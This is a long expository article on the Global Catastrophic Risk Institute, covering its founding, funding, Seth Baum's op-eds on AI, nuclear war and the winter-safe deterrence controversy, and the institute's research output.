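# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: its influence, public writing and place in the field

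## What GCRI is and the field it entered, 2011 to 2014

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that studies threats to human civilization as a whole, including nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011, and Baum's home page still lists him as executive director (Baum, 2026). GCRI describes itself as a nonpartisan bridge between scholars and the people in government and industry who make decisions about risk. It has very few staff and no university backing. Any influence it has must come through its research, its public writing or its contacts with officials, and the evidence for these varies in quality.

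### Founders, sponsor and staff

Baum and Barrett met at the 2010 annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main academic and professional society for the study of risk. Baum co-chaired two sessions there on global catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an event that would severely harm or destroy civilization worldwide. His co-chair, Vanessa Schweizer, had attended the same doctoral program at Carnegie Mellon University as Barrett. In *GCRI Crowdfunding Campaign*, a page of posts from late 2012, Baum recalled that both founders wanted to make a career of the subject, so they compared the organizations already working on it and saw a need for another. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an online meeting place for effective altruists, who try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, Baum (2015) wrote that the founders knew of no institute able to work across all the risks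 with rigorous methods of risk analysis. Risk analysts break an unwanted event down into the steps that could lead to it, estimate how likely and how harmful it is, and compare measures by how much they would lower the risk.

GCRI is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a California charity, rather than a charity in its own right. As GCRI's fiscal sponsor, the charity accepts donations and grants on its behalf, and donors' gifts are tax-deductible. Small American groups use such sponsors when they lack the money or expertise to apply for tax-exempt status themselves, but they then depend on the sponsor to handle their money properly. Kahn (2012) reported for NPR that hundreds of small charities said a different sponsor had cheated them out of nearly a million dollars. GCRI has changed parent organizations at least once. *Meet The Team Tuesdays* (2012), a series of GCRI posts,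 gives its "parent organization" as Blue Marble Space, a nonprofit with roots in astrobiology.

GCRI has no office. Baum said in 2015 that a little steady funding kept it running. At the time, he was the only full-time member of staff. Others worked part-time for pay or volunteered, and many of them were academics whose day jobs overlapped with GCRI's subject.

At first the founders wanted GCRI both to do research and to lead a large community of people working on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2012 they hosted discussions among scholars of nuclear war, including Martin Hellman of Stanford and James Scouras of Johns Hopkins, and held another discussion on why some religious communities regard catastrophe as inevitable. They also compiled a directory of 117 organizations. Recruitment was informal. Grant Wilson, a recent law graduate, wrote to Baum for career advice and later wrote GCRI's first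 academic paper, on international law and dangerous new technologies.

In *February Newsletter*, Baum (2015) told supporters that the community building had succeeded but the research had gone further. He said GCRI would now concentrate on an "integrated assessment", a single study of all the risks and the best ways to reduce them. A few weeks later he called the earlier unfocused mix of projects GCRI's biggest mistake.

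### Global catastrophic risk and existential risk

The field's two main terms, "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", overlap, and people use both loosely. In its narrow sense, existential risk means the risk of human extinction. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider sense, the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. According to *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Baum described both senses and said that "global catastrophic risk" also has a range of meanings, some broad enough to include the Second World War.

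The broad usage is common. The EA Forum's *Global catastrophic risk* defines the term so that a natural pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would count even if it posed no existential threat. Scholars' proposed thresholds vary enormously. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) cites one author who requires the death of a quarter of humanity, and a book by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that puts the minimum between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Baum and Barrett consider such cutoffs arbitrary.

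GCRI uses the term more narrowly, to mean the risk of catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. Baum told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that they often misunderstood this. The emphasis on permanence has an ethical basis, which Baum and Barrett express as a formula. The expected value of an action is the sum, over every possible consequence *c*, of *P*(*c*) × *V*(*c*), where *P* is the probability of the consequence and *V* is its value added up across all places and all future times. They give a unit of welfare the same weight whenever it occurs. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so the total harm from a permanent loss becomes vast. How long the harm lasts can therefore matter more than how many people die at the start.

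That brings GCRI close to Bostrom's wide sense of existential risk, but doesn't fully match it. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war killing everyone and a war killing 99 percent of people is much greater than the difference between the 99 percent war and peace. Baum and Barrett object that Parfit took recovery for granted. If the survivors never rebuilt, the 99 percent war could be a loss comparable to extinction. They apply the same reasoning to much smaller disasters, which also matter if they have permanent effects. GiveWell (2014), drawing on a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman, wrote that GCRI did not strictly limit its research to existential risk but placed strong weight on it.

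### The neighboring institutes

Shulman worked with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. Its researchers, many of them philosophers, developed much of the basic theory of existential risk and studied how future technologies might affect humanity.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than GCRI and, like GCRI, has no university host. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. While GCRI was starting out, MIRI's staff in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on the safety of AI more capable than humans.

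The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Like GCRI, it covers several risks and draws on several disciplines. It started slowly, with one employee in the autumn of 2013 and its first postdoctoral researchers not due until 2015.

Effective altruists made up much of the audience for this work and became a main source of its funding. They compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or hour would do, and some rank preventing extinction near the top because so many future lives depend on it. Baum was already familiar with this way of thinking, having taken part in online discussions of utilitarianism through his blog, Felicifia, in 2006 and 2007.

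GCRI did no technical AI research, so it overlapped little with MIRI. Baum described a loose division of labor with FHI, in which Oxford developed fundamental theory and GCRI made the ideas more applied, though he admitted that this was a simplification. GCRI was harder to distinguish from CSER, because Baum saw many parallels between their approaches and expected CSER to do similar quantitative work. GCRI was still distinctive in its founders' training in risk analysis and in trying to cover the whole range of risks without a famous university's name. Baum told GiveWell that CSER's founders were using their influence and "the Cambridge brand" to gather important people and attract attention.

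### The GiveWell conversation

GiveWell's interest mattered because it was looking for places to direct large sums. Its *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014) described how GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures were exploring the field through their joint Open Philanthropy Project. Two GiveWell analysts, Alexander Berger and Sean Conley, had interviewed Baum the previous October.

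Much of what he told them was about how little is known. He knew of no credible estimate of the total probability of a global catastrophe in the next decade or two. Rees had given humanity a 50 percent chance of surviving the century, but that figure depended on many details that nobody understood well. Baum had made a detailed assessment, with Barrett and Kelly Hostetler, of the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their estimates for a given year ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows how likely people are to respond to a false alarm. People who read a forecast can also act on it and change the outcome.

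He was tentative about trends. He thought total risk would probably rise as technology developed, but had low confidence in this. He thought environmental risk was likely to get worse. Nuclear risk seemed to him to be falling, because the United States and Russia were reducing their arsenals and he expected them to continue.

He was more definite about what to do. He thought grain stores and bunkers would protect against many kinds of catastrophe, and would probably do so more cheaply than settlements in space for at least the next few decades. He expected governments to accept such preparations more readily if they were presented as protection against ordinary droughts and hurricanes. In AI, he saw a reasonable chance of persuading DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build safety into its robotics programs, since the Defense Department already worried about accidents. He also valued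 "champions" inside agencies, such as a colleague who had played that role for catastrophic risk at the Department of Homeland Security until retiring.

Baum named six organizations working across the risks: FHI, CSER, GCRI itself, the Lifeboat Foundation, the Skoll Global Threats Fund and the newly founded Global Challenges Foundation. He said that little research compared the risks with one another. Although GCRI existed to do such research, he said it was not yet clear whether more of it would be worthwhile, and he thought it worth trying in order to find out.

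GiveWell's February 2014 overview of the field rested mainly on two conversations, one with Baum and one with Shulman. GiveWell quoted Baum's definitions and cited his list of precautions for its own list of possible measures. An institute with hardly any staff thus helped to shape how a major future funder first saw the subject. GiveWell's reliance on two conversations also shows how few people there were to ask. It listed seven organizations, and the largest, FHI and MIRI, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year. GiveWell called its investigation "rather cursory" and had no strong understanding of what the existing groups had achieved.

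### Persuasion without the far future

*The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum 2015), published in the journal *Futures*, developed Baum's advice to present grain stores as drought protection into a general strategy. The far future argument, which Bostrom, Parfit and others had made, is that people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of everyone who might live over the coming millions or billions of years. Baum agreed with the argument but doubted whether it motivates anyone to act.

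The evidence suggested that the far-future argument motivates few people. In one survey, people discounted lives saved a hundred years from now at 8 percent a year, so one life saved today counted as much as about 2,200 saved then. In another, respondents thought humanity should plan mainly for the next twenty years or so. Baum acknowledged that none of the research tested the argument directly.

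He proposed two ways around the problem, the first of which relies on timing. Baum went through eight categories of risk and found very few risks that lie only in the far future, such as the gradual warming of the Sun. Nearly all the others could strike within the lifetimes of people now living or their children, who therefore have their own reasons to act. War was one example. Baum now cited the crisis in Ukraine as a reminder of the tension between nuclear powers, and he was less hopeful than he had been with GiveWell.

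The second way relies on side benefits. Baum borrowed the idea of "co-benefits" from climate policy, meaning gains unrelated to the main goal. For example, efficient buildings save money, and eating less meat can improve health. He took "mainstreaming" from disaster management, where it means fitting a precaution into something people already do. A government that strengthens its public health system against ordinary outbreaks also prepares for a catastrophic one, whether or not its officials care about the far future. Baum concluded that people could reduce a large portion of the total risk, "probably a large majority", without any appeal to the far future. He based this on a survey of examples and listed measurement as future work.

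But there are only so many popular measures that require little sacrifice. A country might lower its pandemic risk by keeping its islands under permanent blockade. Governments could give up a promising technology altogether, or impose a carbon tax high enough to hurt. Immediate nuclear disarmament might reduce the risk of global catastrophe but lead to more small wars. Such sacrifices may never be worth making for people who count only their own interests and their children's, though they might be for someone who counts the next million years. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill took that second view much further in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), arguing that effects on the far future are the most important consideration when a society decides how to spend money or a person chooses a career. If they are right, a strategy that starts from what people already want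 could pick the wrong measures as well as too few of them.

Baum accepted much of this. He devoted a section of the paper to costly measures that only the far future might justify, and wrote that if they prove necessary, their supporters will have to appeal to it. He also thought the far future could inspire some people, through analysis or emotion. His conclusion begins, "The far future argument is sound." He differed from its more ardent defenders over where to start. He pointed out that economists had spent decades calculating the best carbon tax while the actual tax stayed at zero in most of the world. He preferred to begin with measures that somebody might adopt, and to identify them by talking to the people in charge. By March 2015 he was spending time at the United Nations, giving talks on nuclear war and getting to know the diplomats, and he thought much of the best work there happened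 in private conversation.

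## Baum's columns and opinion articles, 2012 to 2022

Baum wrote for newspapers before GCRI existed. In 2008, newspapers in Hawaii and Colorado ran his op-ed on assessing catastrophic risks together. At Pennsylvania State University, he taught a sustainability course whose students submitted articles to public outlets. By late December 2009, 18 of that term's 174 students had published articles, according to the log he keeps on his website.

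Once GCRI was under way, Baum wrote for several outlets at once. He wrote about Syria, Ukraine and New York's buses for the Huffington Post. Scientific American's blogs published five of his articles between 2012 and 2016, most of them closer to his research. In the first, days after Hurricane Sandy, he used the storm's effects in the United States and Haiti to discuss how people might survive a global catastrophe. In another, he explained in plain language one of his journal papers, about how a society might cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then suffer another disaster that stopped the spraying and caused sudden warming as well.

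"Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?" (2013) reviewed a book by James Barrat. The book's title echoes the mathematician Irving Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they need ever make. Baum opened with climate change, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and asked whether AI was the defining issue of the age. In 2016 he asked "Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?", about computer copies of human minds. He saw some advantages in letting them take over but thought it might not be wise.

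In October 2014 Baum began a monthly column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself. His first subject was Lake Toba in Indonesia, the site of an enormous prehistoric eruption. Over the following year he covered nuclear war, asteroids, killer robots and nuclear power. He wanted Japan to restart more of its nuclear power plants so that it could phase out coal. The column lapsed for about a year and resumed in October 2016.

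### Robots and artificial intelligence

Baum's 2015 column *Stopping killer robots and other future threats*, which John Payne excerpted for the website Robohub, discussed weapons that would attack without a person deciding each strike. Baum acknowledged that they could take burdens off soldiers. But he warned that an army might kill more if nobody had to bear the emotional weight of each strike, and that a government might start more wars if fewer of its own soldiers died. The weapons could also malfunction, or a tyrant could turn them on people whom human soldiers had refused to attack. Baum admired the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for organizing against a technology before it existed, and thought it was a great example of how to deal with future threats.

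That July, Baum and Trevor White published "When robots kill" on a Guardian blog about the politics of science. They later wrote a book chapter arguing that liability law could handle near-term robots but not some kinds that might come later.

AI experts were divided in the same way over near and distant dangers. Some feared superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people across a wide range of abilities. Others thought this concern distracted from harm AI was already doing, such as automating racial bias. In "Tackling near and far AI threats at once", Baum (2016) argued that the two camps could share much of an agenda. Researchers could stop treating more capable AI as an end in itself and judge their work by its benefit to society. They could also study how to keep a machine from doing damage while pursuing its goal, a problem for both a military drone that must spare civilians and a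 future superintelligence working on the stock market. Governments could build up expertise in AI. Baum thought they had little, partly because AI companies paid so well and partly because so many people in technology disliked regulation on principle.

Baum did not say how to divide money or political attention between people focused on near-term AI and those focused on long-term AI, although competition for both was a large part of their dispute. He developed the idea of reconciling the two groups in an academic paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), where he proposed that the field debate why people develop AI instead of whether to focus on the near or long term.

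Baum's most widely printed article was *Preventing an AI Apocalypse* (2018), written for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers worldwide. The World Economic Forum reprinted it under a different title. The article is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. Baum named distinguished scholars who thought AGI was impossible or too distant to worry about, and others who thought it might threaten human existence. He wrote that everyone else should keep an open mind because experts disagreed. He had recently counted 45 projects in 30 countries that were trying to build AGI, and he thought it unwise to assume that all of them would fail.

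He then compared AGI with asteroids. The US Congress had asked NASA to track large asteroids, although the odds of a collision were only about one in 5,000 per century. Baum put the odds of an AGI catastrophe in the coming century at perhaps as high as one in a hundred or even one in ten, which is 50 to 500 times the odds of a collision. He based this on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern, which are weak evidence for such numbers. Five years earlier he had told GiveWell that he knew of no credible estimate of the total risk of global catastrophe.

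Baum's proposals had changed less than his tone. He still wanted AI developers to listen to policymakers, social scientists and concerned citizens, and hoped to add long-term safety to the policies governments were adopting for existing AI. Both the 2016 column and the 2018 article follow the advice in his *Futures* paper to start from what people already care about, and neither appeals to the far future.

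### Trump, Ukraine and the size of the audience

In December 2016 Baum wrote a column about the American election, "What Trump means for global catastrophic risk". The Bulletin's newsletter, reposted by Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016), introduced the column with the question of whether Donald Trump would increase dangers to human civilization. Baum thought he would, chiefly because an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. He considered Trump erratic, expected difficult confrontations abroad, and concluded that "the probability of a nuclear launch order will be unusually high." In *Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, a short notice on GCRI's website, Robert de Neufville listed the column's other concerns, including conflict with Russia and China, the survival of American democracy, and climate change.

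The column drew more press interest than most of his writing. Quartz's *The experts agree* ran under a headline saying that Trump's election made the end of humanity slightly more likely. The experts were Baum and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. Baum's comments in the interview were milder than the headline. He said people might be pleasantly surprised, and gave some Trump voters credit for trying something new. He conceded that a capable and benevolent dictator might outperform a democracy in some respects. But he worried about variance, because the more power one person holds, the more depends on that person's whims, and the bad outcomes include Hitler and Stalin. John Haltiwanger also covered the story for Elite Daily, in *'Catastrophic Risk' Expert Says Trump's Election Makes End Of World More Likely*.

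The election also changed whom Baum wanted to reach. In a February 2017 newsletter, he recalled the argument of his *Futures* paper, said that GCRI's supporters now had to consider citizens outside their usual academic and intellectual circles, and asked them to talk to friends and family. He next wrote for outlets with a broader readership than the Bulletin's. After the Project Syndicate article, he wrote two for BBC Future, the BBC's science and ideas site: "Why catastrophes can change the course of humanity" in 2019 and "How to evaluate the risk of nuclear war" in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine.

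Baum's log lists more newspapers for the war than for any other topic. He was also discussing the war on Twitter, and the Miami Herald reported his comments. Its owner, McClatchy, distributed the story to 28 other papers. Radio stations in Australia and Britain covered his views, and Newsweek quoted him.

Baum lists eleven reprints of the 2018 article, in places as far apart as Rwanda, Oman, Cambodia, Taiwan and Norway. Editors chose a ready-made article from Project Syndicate, which supplies them with many, rather than each asking GCRI for one. The Rwandan version, *Preventing AI apocalypse* in the New Times, carries Project Syndicate's copyright line, as does the Baum (2018) reprint in Asia Times. Someone at each paper still thought it worth the space, and the reprints put GCRI's name before readers who would never see a journal article. The list does not show how many people read the piece,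 whether any of them held office, or what they did afterwards. The article did not lead to regular work for Project Syndicate, whose *Seth Baum* page shows only that one piece. Similarly, the 28 newspapers of 2022 all ran a single story that one company shared among its own titles.

### The dispute over winter-safe deterrence

There is a detailed record of what readers thought of one of Baum's columns, "Deterrence, without nuclear winter", which the Bulletin published on 9 March 2015. The column was a summary of a longer paper, *Winter-Safe Deterrence* (2015), in the journal Contemporary Security Policy.

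Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure that would follow if smoke from burning cities rose into the upper atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. Climate scientists had returned to the subject in 2007 with modern models. They most often studied a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 bombs about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Temperatures would fall by about 1.25°C in the first year. Harvests in China and the American Midwest would shrink by roughly 10 to 30 percent, and one analyst estimated that at least two billion people would be at risk of starvation. The world then had about 16,000 nuclear weapons.

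Baum asked how many nuclear weapons the world could safely keep, and answered that nobody knows. He thought the climate models were fairly good, but hardly anyone had studied how people would cope with the effects. Given the weight he put on permanent harm, he wanted a low limit until research showed that a higher one was safe. He settled on about 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons for all countries together, half the number in the India–Pakistan war scenario. The figure was a judgment about how careful to be, since climate models alone could not supply one. He admitted that even this limit was no guarantee, because a war with 50 weapons might set off a new arms race and then a larger war.

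Every nuclear state except North Korea would have had to cut its arsenal radically. Governments keep these weapons largely to deter attack, so Baum looked for other ways to deter without risking a nuclear winter, which he called winter-safe deterrence. He described this as "ethics with strategy", reasoning that states are more likely to adopt a policy that also serves their own aims. He considered conventional, cyber, chemical, biological and specialized nuclear weapons. He ruled out contagious biological weapons because they could themselves cause a global catastrophe, but placed non-contagious ones among the most promising substitutes. He called these results tentative and acknowledged that he had paid limited attention to political acceptability.

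That was a serious gap in a proposal meant to appeal to governments. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop or possess any biological weapon, contagious or not, and about 170 countries had joined it. Baum had not known that the treaty's fortieth anniversary fell that same month.

Specialists in biological weapons objected on Twitter almost immediately. In *Debate Page*, his chronology of the dispute, Baum gives Kathryn McLaughlin and Piers Millett of the consultancy Biosecu.re most of the credit for starting the discussion. He happened to be attending a biosecurity workshop hosted by another institute at the time, and some people thought the idea came from that institute.

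Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent disarmament researcher, replied with a parody, *Nuclear outrage!* (2015), on the blog Arms Control Law. He proposed using small nuclear explosions to stop epidemics, then told his outraged readers that Baum's reasoning had the same form. Baum had praised the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as great successes, but Zanders thought the praise was worthless because Baum's proposal would mean breaking them.

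The Bulletin then opened an online roundtable. In *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Gregory Koblentz (2015) set aside law and morality and argued that biological weapons would not deter anyone. Their effects are hard to predict, and a prepared country can defend itself against them. They also depend on secrecy, whereas deterrence requires a state to show an enemy what it can do. During the Cold War the superpowers could display their nuclear forces without helping the other side defend itself, but a state that revealed a biological arsenal would show its enemy what to prepare for.

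Martin Furmanski (2015), a physician and medical historian, also concluded that a deterrent must guarantee retaliation, which biological weapons cannot do. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Koblentz's colleague at George Mason University, wrote two pieces arguing that biological weapons were unsuitable as a deterrent and no alternative to nuclear weapons. These criticisms were damaging because a reader could accept everything Baum wrote about nuclear winter, and even his willingness to reconsider a treaty, and still find that biological weapons would not work as a substitute.

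Gigi Kwik Gronvall (2015), in *The biological weapons ban increases US security*, added the legal and moral case. She also warned that most countries have the technical ability to make biological weapons, so lifting the ban could spread them quickly. In her second contribution, *Deterring conflict, getting to zero* (2015), she argued more broadly that governments would not in practice swap nuclear weapons for any substitute. They would own both, and the difficulties of negotiating nuclear reductions would remain. She preferred to work toward zero nuclear weapons by steps such as bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force and storing warheads apart from their missiles.

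Some disarmament advocates disliked the premise itself. *What if nuclear war no longer resulted in nuclear winter*, in Foreign Policy In Focus, pointed out that Baum's "win-win" would still be a loss for everyone killed in a war without a nuclear winter, and questioned whether he wanted disarmament at all.

Brett Edwards (2015), in *The "false allure" of biological weapons deterrence*, was fairer to Baum than the first reactions on Twitter had been. He read the paper as a provocative thought experiment that included several of the caveats its critics accused it of lacking. He did not object to its appearing in an academic journal, but he criticized the Bulletin for printing the idea for a general audience without marking it as controversial. Zanders was harsher, concluding from the replies he and other critics received that the magazine's staff welcomed the row because it brought visitors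 to the website. In its newsletter of 20 March, the Bulletin told readers that Baum's suggestion had "generated considerable debate" and invited them to follow it (copy on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, *The winter-safe deterrence debate, biological weapons, effects of a nuclear detonation above*, 2015).

Baum replied twice in the roundtable. In May he returned to nuclear winter itself in *The Risk of Nuclear Winter* (2015), written for the Federation of American Scientists, and repeated that its effects on people were uncertain and under-studied. Contemporary Security Policy held its own symposium that summer, and the contributors included Zanders, Christian Enemark of Aberystwyth University and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House. Baum welcomed their criticism in his reply, *Winter-safe deterrence as a practical contribution to reducing nuclear winter risk* (2015). He wrote that it had helped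 refine the concept and had given him a first sense of how others might receive it.

Baum conceded the main point, writing on the debate page that the discussion had produced several reasons why non-contagious biological weapons were "not so promising after all". He said he would have phrased things differently if he had known about the anniversary. But he complained that the tone had not always been collegial, and feared that harsh treatment would push scholars toward safer and less original ideas.

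The column drew one of the largest responses to any of GCRI's work, but that response is a poor measure of its influence. In about four weeks it led to a roundtable of eleven pieces and a run of articles elsewhere, and the next year the paper was on a shortlist of five for its journal's annual prize. Most of the argument, however, concerned the biological weapons, a part of the proposal that Baum later largely gave up. Koblentz expressly left aside the merits of winter-safe deterrence, and neither he nor Gronvall, Furmanski or Edwards disputed the limit of 50 weapons, the claim with the largest consequences for policy. The people who answered were mostly experts on biological weapons. Baum would have needed to persuade people in nuclear arms control, and Zanders asked in March why none of them had challenged the idea.

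Baum's column influenced some of its critics, though not in the way he had intended. Edwards expected no other expert to adopt the proposal, but he noticed that it had made some of his colleagues think again about why biological weapons are banned. For years they had mostly discussed how to enforce the ban.

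## Research output, citations and money beside larger institutes, 2015 to 2024

Baum could write columns by himself, but he would need more people for the integrated assessment he had promised GCRI's supporters. GCRI's income grew after 2015, though much of the new money was only for work on AI.

### Grants and donors

Some of that money came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk then pledged $10 million. Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first grants. FLI announced the 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

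The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence* lists a recommended $100,000 for Baum under the name of GCRI's fiscal sponsor. GCRI's *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project* lists the team as Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They planned to break the creation of superintelligence into steps and estimate how likely each was and when it might happen. One of their tools was the fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They could then calculate how much a measure would help, such as a government rule requiring developers to build in safety features.

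GCRI's share was about 1.4 percent of the round. FLI recommended $1.5 million, fifteen times as much, for a new Oxford and Cambridge center on AI strategy led by Bostrom.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell's project with Good Ventures, contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's round. The only Open Philanthropy money known to have reached GCRI came through this competition. Open Philanthropy's records list several direct grants to FHI, including $3,121,861 for its research scholars programs in 2021 and $400,000 for administrative support. Baum had helped Open Philanthropy with its first overview of the field, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), but GCRI received no comparable support from the grantmaker.

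GCRI's steadiest donor was a private individual, Gordon Irlam. At the end of 2018 he gave $250,000 for work on AI during 2019, mainly to pay Baum and Robert de Neufville. GCRI had spent about $140,000 in all of 2018. Irlam told GCRI that it had done "solid and important work", and "on a very small budget", and that he hoped it could now scale up. Baum called the gift a first step toward raising $1.5 million, which would let GCRI start growing. He next wanted to bring Barrett on full-time.

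GCRI grew, but not on that scale. It spent a total of about $1.3 million from 2019 to 2022, less than Baum had hoped to raise to start expanding. By the end of 2022 it was seeking only enough money to continue its current operations. Barrett was still its director of research, but he was leading a project on AI risk management as a fellow and analyst at two Berkeley organizations.

Irlam also paid for AI work in 2020 and 2021, and GCRI announced another $200,000 from him for 2022. His first gift covered six projects, including studies of how companies govern their AI work, how to avoid dangerous races between AI developers, and whether AI ethics gives too little weight to animals and other nonhumans. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* credits his continued funding for that year's heavy focus on AI. GCRI had set out to compare all the risks, but many of its projects were now about AI, the one risk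 its steadiest donor would fund.

GCRI had more freedom with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn and other wealthy donors make grants. The EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* puts GCRI's total from the fund at nearly $450,000 by June 2022. Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* reports that one award, which GCRI could spend on any part of its work, consisted of $90,000 from Tallinn and $50,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Tallinn had also helped to found CSER and FLI, so GCRI depended partly on a man with close ties to two neighboring institutes.

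### The collapse of FTX and the question of pluralism

GCRI had so few donors that it had reason to consider where the field's money came from. In 2022 the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency company, briefly became a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. FTX collapsed that November amid allegations of fraud. GCRI issued a formal statement expressing sympathy for the victims and arguing that "not all funding is equal", since some sources are ethically and legally better than others. It thought that organizations should judge a funder's merits before taking its money.

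The advice was sensible but came after the collapse, and small institutes would find it the hardest to follow. At the end of 2021 GCRI had about $600,000 in cash and pledges, enough for less than two years, while MIRI had about $30 million, enough for roughly five. An organization with MIRI's reserves can turn down a doubtful donor more easily than one with GCRI's, which may have to let a member of staff go as a result.

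GCRI issued another statement in 2022, on pluralism. It wrote that people in the field should expect and consider a variety of views, and that it wanted to support a pluralistic field. According to its annual report, the range of views in its own publications prompted the statement.

GCRI also disagreed with some of the field's most prominent authors. That year it published a review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The review praised the book's scholarship and readability, but objected that Ord concentrated on only the most extreme catastrophes and was too confident that civilization would recover from the rest. Baum and Barrett had made much the same objection to Parfit. The objection matters to donors because those who expect survivors to rebuild will spend less on preventing disasters that leave many people alive.

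In May 2023, researchers from several institutions met at a workshop on pluralism run by FHI and CSER. They drew up the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which acknowledged that the field was not yet pluralistic enough and committed its supporters to changing that. GCRI had taken up the subject first, but the statement's opening does not credit it with the idea.

### What the money bought

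GCRI's spending peaked at $415,000 in 2021, when it was able to hire the ethicist Andrea Owe. That year CSER spent about $1.3 million, roughly three times as much as GCRI, and MIRI spent about $7.5 million, roughly eighteen times as much. There is no figure for FHI, which was reportedly unable to share its finances because Oxford had stopped it from raising funds.

GCRI's AI work in 2021 included a primer on collective action, which explained how economists analyze situations where everyone gains from cooperation but each party is tempted to defect. Baum and Owe wrote about AI and sustainability and argued that statements of AI principles should give some weight to animals. GCRI also published a statement condemning the January attack on the US Capitol.

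Irlam and others thought GCRI produced a lot for its money, but papers per dollar is a weak measure of an institute's worth, partly because the result depends heavily on what counts as a paper. GCRI reported nine publications for 2022 on a budget of about $350,000, or roughly $39,000 each. Only three were research articles in journals. The others were a book review, a book chapter, one article each for BBC Future and a British defense institute, and two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Counting only the journal research articles raises the figure to about $117,000 each.

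Budgets are also hard to compare. According to the 2014 overview, FHI's budget covered conferences and the overhead that Oxford charged. Many of GCRI's collaborators drew their salaries elsewhere, so its accounts left out part of the labor behind its papers. MIRI is even harder to compare. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its research private, so a count of its publications after that shows very little about what it achieved, though in late 2020 it announced that the research program it had begun in 2017 had been a disappointment.

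GCRI published papers more slowly in 2019, even though its spending had risen by nearly 80 percent and it had taken on a second full-time employee. Its staff attributed the slowdown partly to the timing of publication and partly to a decision to favor quality over quantity. They also did work that doesn't appear in publication lists. In 2022 GCRI received 73 inquiries from people who wanted advice or a chance to collaborate, spoke with 54 of them, and made 22 introductions. The participants came from 26 countries. Some of them may go on to do more for the field than another journal article would, but GCRI's figures don't cover what happened after the introductions.

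The 2022 publications also show how slowly research funding leads to papers. GCRI described its research that year as heavily focused on AI, but hardly any of its nine publications were about AI. They covered volcanoes and asteroids, pandemic refuges, nuclear war, climate change, and the ethics of expanding into space. One article, on the value of nonhuman things, touched on AI among other subjects. Dividing the year's papers by its grants would therefore match Irlam's money with work that he mostly had not paid for.

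### The surveys of AGI projects

GCRI's surveys of AGI projects were probably easier for others to use than most of its papers. Baum took the count of 45 projects in his Project Syndicate article from his 2017 survey. McKenna Fitzgerald and colleagues at GCRI updated it in 2020. Both surveys were meant for people concerned with ethics, risk and policy, who needed to know which groups were trying to build AGI and what they said they wanted it for.

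The update found that companies claimed ethical or humanitarian aims significantly more often than academic projects did. This finding is based on the groups' public statements, and classifying them required judgment. Companies have customers and regulators to reassure, whereas university researchers may see no need to mention humanity.

Even so, there were almost no other surveys like these. Readers who rejected all of Baum's arguments about AGI could still use his list to find out who was working on it.

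### GCRI in the field's literature

*The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, allows a broader view of GCRI's academic standing. It is the first systematic bibliometric analysis of the whole field, based on counts of publications, authors, references and citations. In July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, an open catalog of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

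They then used a computer program to group the documents into clusters by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works. The method gives less weight to references that appear often, because two papers that both cite a very popular book may have little else in common. The researchers read titles and abstracts and voted to remove clusters on unrelated subjects, such as medical papers that used "existential risk" in connection with a patient's illness. Ten clusters remained, including AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, food security and the field's founding texts.

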